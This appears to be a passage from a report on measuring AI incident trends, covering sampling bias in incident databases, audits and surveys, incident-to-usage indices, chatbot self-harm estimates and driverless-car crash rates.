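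The researchers tried six corrections. One was post-stratification with 20 strata, which combined ten elevation bands with whether a square contained any protected land. Volunteers might avoid high ground and favour nature reserves, and elevation and protection also affect where heather grows. All six corrections improved the estimated trend, but none came close to the true decline, and none of their 95 per cent intervals included it.

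Allowing for elevation and protected land reduced the correlation to −0.018 in the first period and changed it to +0.035 in the second. A random sample of this many squares would typically have a correlation of about 0.002 in either direction. Because the signs are opposite, an underestimate in the first period is followed by an overestimate in the second, which creates a false rise in the trend instead of cancelling out.

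Adjusting for more variables can make estimates worse. In an earlier version of the study, Boyd and colleagues adjusted for a wider set, and their estimates for the second period were generally worse than the raw figure. A variable is useful if it affects both the outcome and the chance of being in the sample. For AI, a country's income might qualify, since it probably affects how people use AI and how many journalists there are to report on it. The six methods gave similar results, so the choice of variables seems to matter more than the choice of method.

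In *Using causal diagrams and superpopulation models to correct geographic biases*, Boyd, Botham and colleagues (2025) ask experts to draw a diagram of what causes both the wildlife pattern and the recording pattern, and use it to choose which variables to correct for. They simulated a landscape of 250,000 sites with data from 1 per cent of them. The correction removed the bias when they had measured the right variable perfectly, and removed some of it when the measure was imperfect. A very thin sample can therefore be enough if analysts understand why it is thin, but that condition is hard to meet for AI incidents.

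### A checklist for trends

*ROBITT* (Boyd, Powney and colleagues, 2022) turns these concerns into 17 questions for anyone who publishes a trend in wildlife. The name stands for Risk-Of-Bias In studies of Temporal Trends in ecology. Researchers begin by defining the population their claim is about. They then ask, separately for geography, environment and species, whether their data represent that population and whether the data come from the same part of it throughout. Records from one valley may show that valley's trend well even if they are a poor guide to the country, but records that come from a different valley each decade may not show the trend in any one valley or in the country.

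Applied to the two regions, the main questions might have these answers:

| Question | Answer for regions A and B |
|---|---|
| What is the claim about? | All AI incidents among the two regions' one billion users |
| Do the records represent them? | No: region B has 60 per cent of the users and 1 per cent of the records |
| Has coverage stayed the same? | Unknown: one new contributor could double region B's count |
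| What will the analyst do? | Find independent evidence of region B's recording probability, or limit the claim to region A |

Boyd and colleagues suspect that many researchers will end up narrowing their claims. For AI, the data are much more likely to support "recorded incidents rose in the United States" than a claim about the whole world. ROBITT can't show how large a bias is, which generally takes a random sample for comparison.

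### Small surveys and large databases

In the most structured wildlife surveys, organisers choose the sites, ideally at random, and volunteers count by the same method every year. Many national bird surveys use such a standard method. Random selection prevents any consistent link between a site's wildlife and its chance of being chosen. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that this makes the correlation in Meng's formula shrink in proportion to 1 / √*N*, where *N* is the population size.

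A designed survey usually has less bias than crowdsourced reports but more random error, because it is smaller. *Missing data as data* notes that the combined error is what matters. A random sample of 100 of the 10,000 AI incidents would estimate the share that injure someone with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, while the estimate from the database of 1,000 incidents was off by 20 points.

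Real surveys rarely get a fully random sample. Volunteers may refuse to visit a dull or distant site, or stop going after its habitat deteriorates, which leaves the healthier sites in the survey. A hospital might similarly leave an AI safety survey after a serious failure. A large dataset can also be more accurate than a small survey if it covers nearly everything. Meng compares a random sample of 1 per cent of a population, of whom 60 per cent respond, with administrative records covering 80 per cent. The records would be less accurate only if the correlation between being included and the value being measured were more than about 26 times as large as in the survey, or about 13 times if the records covered half the population. A company's nearly complete logs might therefore be better than a small survey with many refusals, at least for that company's own products.

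An *integrated model* fits the random and non-random samples together, treating both as measurements of the same underlying numbers. *Bayesian predictive inference when integrating a non-probability sample and a probability sample* (2023) uses one sample to form a starting estimate of the quantities they share, then updates it with the other. Its conclusion, like that of earlier work, is that the non-random sample should supplement the random one. Meng likewise recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size alone would give them.

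For AI, the small source could be an audit. Suppose inspectors examine a random 2 per cent of the organisations that use AI in region B and find six incidents. The estimate for the whole region is then 300, with a 95 per cent interval of about 110 to 650 if incidents are spread independently across organisations. The database has three incidents from the region, so the estimated recording probability is about 1 per cent, which is the figure needed for weighting.

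Combining an audit with a database can also go wrong. Suppose incidents in region A rise by 25 per cent, from 1,200 to 1,500, while the share that reaches the database rises from 20 to 24 per cent. The database goes from 240 incidents to 360, up 50 per cent. An audit of 2 per cent of organisations finds 24 incidents and then 30, up 25 per cent. The result of combining them depends on how much the model allows the recording probability to change:

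| Assumption about the recording probability | Estimated growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | +48% | +26% to +73% |
| It changes by no more than about 20 per cent either way | +45% | +15% to +83% |
| It can change by any amount | +25% | −27% to +114% |

If the recording probability is assumed constant, the database's larger counts outweigh the audit's, and the interval just misses the true growth of 25 per cent. If the probability can change freely, the database adds nothing to the estimate of growth, and the audit alone is too small to show whether incidents rose or fell. The middle assumption gives an interval that includes the true growth, but its width depends on a judgement about how quickly recording can change. A larger audit would reduce the need for that judgement. The database would still be useful for finding examples and for identifying which types of incident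 an audit should look for.

### Random samples of conversations

A chatbot company could draw a random sample of its conversations each month and have reviewers judge them by fixed rules. Because the sample would include harmless conversations, the company could calculate the rate of harmful ones, and press coverage wouldn't affect that rate. OpenAI has already published figures on its users' conversations about suicide, and Mengesha and colleagues used those figures in their estimate of self-harm cases.

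Harmful conversations may be rare, so the samples have to be large. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten harmful ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 50 per cent rise in that rate between two years, a study would need roughly 800,000 conversations from each year.

A company could save work by using software to flag suspicious conversations and reviewing a larger share of those. Suppose the software flags 10,000 of a million conversations. Reviewers read 2,000 of the flagged ones and find 100 harmful, so each counts as 5. They also read 2,000 of the other 990,000 and find one harmful, which counts as 495. The estimated total is 500 + 495 = 995 harmful conversations, and nearly half of that comes from a single conversation. The weights are correct because the company chose the sampling probabilities, but it would need to read many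 more unflagged conversations to get a steady estimate.

Conversation samples can't show what happened after a user closed the chat. They also leave out models that people run on their own computers, and people who were harmed by AI without using it, such as deepfake victims. Privacy rules may restrict what reviewers can read. An outside auditor would need to check that the company had sampled from all its conversations, including those on its business products.

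### Household surveys

A household survey could reach some of the people whom conversation samples miss. Researchers would ask a random sample of adults whether, in the past year, they had, for example, lost money to a voice-cloning scam or received dangerous advice from a chatbot. If 1 per cent of 10,000 people said yes, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. Asking the same question every year in regions A and B would give comparable trends, even if region B had no journalists covering AI.

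*Public opinion trends in American society* notes that people who refuse to take part can bias a survey when their reason for refusing is related to what it measures. If 60 per cent of victims respond but only 50 per cent of other people do, a true victimisation rate of 1 per cent appears as 1.2 per cent. This error would not distort the trend if both response rates stayed the same, but victims might become more willing to respond after a year of news about AI scams.

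Surveys also miss harm that people don't know about or don't connect with AI, such as an unfair credit score. And they can't count very rare events. The 300 incidents in region B are one per two million users, so a survey of 10,000 users would almost certainly find none. Household surveys work better for common harms, many of which would never reach an incident database.

### Fixed panels of countries and deployers

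For rarer incidents, researchers could choose a panel of countries and search each one's news and court records every year, in the local languages and for the same number of hours. If they chose the countries at random with known probabilities, they could weight the results to represent the rest of the world. Keeping the same panel would prevent a false rise caused by editors adding new countries, and a search that found nothing would count as an observation. The searches would still miss incidents that nobody published, and changes in press freedom or the search tools could affect the trend.

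If a panel of hospitals, banks and other organisations that deploy AI gave inspectors access to complaints and system logs, the inspectors could find incidents that never became public and calculate rates per decision or per patient. The panel would have to include organisations that would rather not take part, because volunteers may have better safety records. It would also need new members each year, since a panel chosen in 2026 would gradually stop representing the organisations that use AI. If most members stayed from year to year, researchers could measure change within the same organisations and use the new members to check whether recent adopters have more incidents.

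## Are incidents rising faster than the use of AI?

Correcting a count for missed records shows how many incidents really happen. To find out whether AI is becoming safer to use, analysts have to divide by exposure instead, but the result still depends on the recording probability. In the earlier notation, the two calculations are

*C* / *p* = *E* × *h* (correcting for recording)

*C* / *E* = *h* × *p* (dividing by exposure)

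This invented example shows how far apart the answers can be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a chatbot | 1 million | 10 million | × 10 |
| Harmful conversations | 4,000 | 10,000 | × 2.5 |
| Harmful conversations per million | 4,000 | 1,000 | × 0.25 |
| Recording probability | 10% | 5% | × 0.5 |
| Recorded incidents | 400 | 500 | × 1.25 |
| Recorded incidents per million conversations | 400 | 50 | × 0.125 |

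In the second year, each conversation is 75 per cent less likely to be harmful, but there are two and a half times as many harmful conversations. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot would want to know the rate, while a crisis service preparing to help the people it harms would need the total. Recorded incidents per million conversations fall by 87.5 per cent, which exaggerates the improvement because a smaller share of incidents is recorded.

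### An index of incidents against use

Trout and colleagues tried to measure incidents relative to use for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems, much as road deaths are measured per mile. Between 2023 and 2025, their incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting value and their usage index rose to 19.26 times. The ratio of incidents to use therefore fell to 19.6 per cent of its starting value.

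Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for other insurers. An insurer benefits if customers think AI is risky enough to insure but safe enough to adopt. This interest is a reason to check how Trout and the co-authors built the index, though it doesn't clearly favour one result.

| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
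| Frontier AI incidents in the AI Incident Database | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| Lawsuits over frontier AI | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| OpenAI's moderation actions, notices it received under EU law, and content it reported to a US child-protection centre | Daily ChatGPT messages |
| Accounts that Anthropic banned, and content it reported to the same centre | Tokens (fragments of text) that models process |
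| | Business spending on access to models |

Trout and colleagues set each series to 1 in 2023 and averaged the series in each column. They counted business spending twice, because the other usage series mostly describe consumers.

To test the result, they recalculated the ratio without each of the nine series, and then without each of the 36 pairs. The ratio fell in 44 of these 45 variants. Leaving out a single series gave a final ratio between 11.2 and 30.9 per cent.

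The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, and the ratio rose sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the remaining data. OpenAI has only partial figures for 2023, and Anthropic's only figure for that year is a zero, which can't be the base for a growth ratio. That explanation is fair, but it means the comparison with 2023 relies mainly on incidents and lawsuits, both of which depend on someone making the harm public. If harm became less likely to be made public, both series would understate its growth, and removing one series at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

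The published figures also don't match the method described. Leaving out ChatGPT's weekly users raises the usage index from 19.26 to 33.58. But the method averages five series and counts one of them twice, so removing one of the others can raise the index by at most a fifth, to 23.1. Trout and colleagues may have handled the series with missing data in a way they don't explain.

The exact figure of 19.6 per cent is therefore doubtful, but incidents also grew more slowly than use in the individual series. Frontier AI incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while business spending grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell to 8.7 per cent of their 2023 level. Lawsuits per dollar fell to 12.1 per cent.

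Trout and colleagues call their conclusion "directional but not definitive". They have only three yearly data points, and their incident index mixes harm that happened with misuse that companies stopped and claims that courts haven't decided. Failures inside businesses, their main concern, rarely become public. They think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, and contrast a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2025, but the index counts every incident equally.

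### How far would recording have to fall?

The ratio of 0.196 is the change in the harm rate multiplied by the change in the recording probability. This makes it possible to work out how much recording would have to change to overturn the conclusion, assuming that the usage index measures exposure correctly:

| Recording probability from 2023 to 2025 | Implied change in harm per use |
|---|---|
| Doubled | −90% |
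| Stayed the same | −80% |
| Halved | −61% |
| Fell to about a fifth | none |
| Fell to a tenth | +96% |

If the share of incidents that get recorded fell 5.1-fold, for example from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, harm per use would be unchanged and the true number of incidents would have risen 19-fold, as use did.

A fivefold drop in two years is large, but a 24 per cent fall in the pass rate at each of the six filters between a harm and a record would be enough to produce it, without a collapse at any one stage. Some drop is plausible, given that Trout and colleagues suspect underreporting is growing.

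A shift towards uses that outsiders rarely see would also lower the average probability that an incident is recorded. Suppose that 10 per cent of incidents among consumers become public, but only 1 per cent of those inside businesses do. If consumers had 90 per cent of all incidents in 2023, their share would have to fall to about 9 per cent by 2025 for this shift alone to cause a fivefold drop in the average. That change seems too extreme for the shift to be the whole explanation, but a smaller shift could be part of it.

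Errors in the usage index also affect the break-even point. If the index overstates the growth in opportunities for harm by a factor of 2.5, recording would only have to halve to erase the decline.

### Users, messages, tokens, spending or hours

Only one of Trout and colleagues' comparisons uses incident and usage figures from the same company. OpenAI's combined moderation figure grew by a factor of 5.1 between 2024 and 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew by a factor of 5.8. In this better-matched comparison, the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 12 per cent in a year, a much smaller improvement than the overall index's average fall of 56 per cent a year.

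Dividing by users instead of messages reverses the result. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady within each year, the average rose from 220 million in 2024 to 575 million in 2025.

| Measure of ChatGPT use | Growth from 2024 to 2025 | Change in moderation figure per unit |
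|---|---|---|
| Daily messages | × 5.8 | −12% |
| Weekly users | × 2.6 | +95% |

Each message became slightly less likely to lead to moderation, but the average user sent about 2.2 times as many messages, so a user became almost twice as likely to encounter it. Neither result shows how harm itself changed, since OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations.

Trout and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, can use many times more tokens for a small gain in performance. If a model uses ten times as many tokens to give the same advice, dividing incidents by tokens makes it look ten times safer. Google's token count also includes the AI answers it adds to ordinary searches.

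*Spending* is easier to relate to business use, but it leaves out models that companies build for themselves. It understates growth in use when prices fall and overstates it when customers switch to more expensive models for the same work. Business spending is also a poor match for the AI Incident Database, because most of the incidents in the index involve consumers.

For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of miles driven would be the hours they work, which none of the five usage series measures. Suppose incidents rise from 100 to 300 while agent sessions double from 1 million to 2 million, and the average session lengthens from 6 minutes to 30. Incidents per session rise by 50 per cent, but incidents per hour fall by 70 per cent. The rate per session would matter more to someone deciding whether to give an agent a task, and the rate per hour to someone comparing agents over the same number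 of working hours. Even with the Loss of Control Observatory's 4.9-fold rise in incidents, the rate per hour could have fallen if agents worked ten times as many hours by the end of the period.

None of these measures suits people who are harmed by AI without using it. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. The number of American internet users hardly changed, so complaints per user, a measure of the danger to an ordinary person, rose by about half. But if scammers made three times as many attempts, complaints per attempt, a measure of how often a scam works, fell by about half. Nobody has a reliable count of attempts, or of how many complaints involved deepfakes, so Mengesha and colleagues decline to say whether deepfake investment scams are becoming more or less harmful per attempt.

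### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues were able to estimate a rate for self-harm. They estimated how many American chatbot conversations went badly in 2024 and in 2025 (4 million in 2025), as well as the total number of conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
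| Conversations that went badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The paper prints the last calculation as 3 / 1.7, which would mean a rise, but the correct ratio is 1.7 / 3, or about 0.57 using the rounded figures. Chatbots handled these conversations better on average in 2025, but about 1.6 million more of them went badly.

Mengesha and colleagues sort results like this into four categories:

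| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

The self-harm case is "Mitigating", but they warn that total harm can still be large and growing under that label. They call a case "Unclassifiable" and give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, experts can't agree on a range, or the direction of the trend is unclear. Besides deepfake scams, they gave no estimate for AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms or for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition.

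They use simulation to account for uncertainty. For self-harm, they judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then repeatedly drew random values within those margins and classified each draw. "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6 per cent, "Unclassifiable" 31.6 per cent and "Escalating" 9.8 per cent.

The 58.6 per cent is the weight the method gives to "Mitigating", not the probability that chatbots became safer. With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82.3 per cent of draws and rises in 13.5 per cent, with almost no change in the rest. The method subtracts the second figure from the first and treats the result, 68.8 per cent, as the share it can classify. It then divides this share among the categories in proportion to their draws, which gives "Mitigating" about 59 per cent. The weight also depends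 heavily on how wrong the analysts think the harm estimates could be. It would be 39 per cent if the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3, and 79 per cent with a factor of 1.5.

The estimates of exposure start from the number of Americans using any chatbot each week, which rises from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply this percentage to every chatbot in every month of 2024 and 2025.

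This assumption affects the totals but not the rate, because total harm is the number of relevant conversations multiplied by the share that went badly. If the true percentage for 2024 was 0.25 instead of 0.15, 4 million conversations went badly that year and total harm didn't rise. The share that went badly would still have fallen from 60 to 33 per cent.

The apparent improvement therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's figures on how well its models respond. Mengesha and colleagues use them to estimate that 60 per cent of responses were undesirable from January 2024 to July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October to December. OpenAI has an interest in showing progress, and its figures are for "challenging" conversations, which may go badly more often than ordinary ones. If its models improved by the same proportion in ordinary conversations, the trend would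 still be right even if the totals were too high.

Other chatbots had about a third of users in 2025. If 60 per cent of their responses were still undesirable that year, the overall share of undesirable responses would have fallen to about 42 per cent instead of 33. Even if all their responses had been undesirable, the overall share would have been about 56 per cent, still below the 2024 estimate. The decline is thus fairly robust to differences between companies, as long as OpenAI's own improvement is real.

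Yearly totals also don't show what changed within 2025. If the number of users grew steadily, these assumptions imply that roughly 600,000 conversations went badly in July but little more than 100,000 a month in the last quarter, compared with an average of 200,000 a month in 2024. By the end of 2025, monthly harm would have been below its 2024 average, even though the total for the year was higher. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

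### Driverless cars

Companies that operate driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so the count doesn't depend on journalists. Waymo, a robotaxi company, also publishes how far its cars drive. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

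The latest peer-reviewed crash rates cover 56.7 million of those miles and come from Waymo's own research. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) measures Waymo's crashes against police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same places. It found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer intersection crashes, as eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports.

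A newer study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers founded, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report 1.28 crashes per million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower overall, ranging from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

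This result depends on which crashes count. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. Without this filter, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate.

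Human crashes, however, are badly undercounted. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the unreported share at around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Doubling the human rate to allow for this reverses the comparison again:

| Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All reported Waymo crashes; police-reported human crashes | 7.4 | 4.1 |
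| Waymo crashes a person might report; police-reported human crashes | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| All reported Waymo crashes; human crashes including unreported ones | 7.4 | 8.1 |

The second comparison is the fairest of the three, but it relies on the researchers' judgement about what people would report. Comparing insurance claims avoids the need for that judgement. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population.

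Injury rates are also harder to interpret because a driverless car can be empty. Teoh and colleagues found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, but nobody was on board in 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, but better driving doesn't account for all of the reduction.

In the same data, Waymo's police-reportable crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, while its driverless miles rose from about 9 million to 40 million. Its crash rate therefore fell by about a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, while the rate for human drivers hardly changed. There were too few crashes to be sure that Waymo improved, since a rough 95 per cent interval for the change in its rate runs from a 62 per cent fall to a 19 per cent rise.

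Comparisons with 2025 are harder because the reporting rules changed on 16 June that year. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that companies must still report crashes that kill someone, send anyone to hospital, set off an airbag, require a tow or involve hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They must report lesser damage only if it is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car struck something. NHTSA designed these limits to leave out many cases where another vehicle hits a stationary driverless car. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information.

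In half of the 736 earlier crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the driverless car was stationary and the damage was too minor for a typical police report. Many similar crashes would no longer appear in the count.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the trend for all driverless cars without adjusting for the new rules. They took 537 incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025 from NHTSA's data, and estimated that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, and "Mitigating" received a weight of 91 per cent.

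At the 2024 rate, companies would have made about 1,760 reports in 2025. Waymo's mileage suggests that roughly two-thirds of the year's driving came after the rules changed. In that case, the new rules could explain the whole decline if they removed about 63 per cent of the reports that companies would otherwise have made after the change. A cut that large is possible, since Teoh and colleagues judged 78 per cent of earlier crashes too minor to report to the police, but the new rules still cover some minor crashes. The 91 per cent weight therefore gives too much confidence that driverless cars became safer.

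The mileage is also uncertain because most companies don't publish theirs. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's total using the average of two estimates of its market share, 49 per cent based on miles and 68 per cent based on crash reports. The second assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors, which is one of the things a crash rate is meant to test. Using either estimate alone gives a 2025 rate of between about 4.4 and 7.5 incidents per million miles.

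Analysts could reduce the effect of the rule change by comparing only crashes that companies had to report both before and after it. Crashes with airbag deployments are a good choice. Tow-aways are less reliable because, as Jang (2026) explains in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, companies tow cars that can't resume driving themselves even when the damage is slight. In the federal data, only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159.

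Jang also included companies that don't publish their mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. We can't tell from this how often driverless cars crash, because their share would also be small if they had as many single-vehicle crashes as human drivers and far more of every other kind.

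Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to release its driverless mileage voluntarily. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to make the others report theirs. It said its crash-reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects rather than to compare companies, and that the agency can ask for mileage during an investigation. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may give researchers another chance to argue for including mileage.
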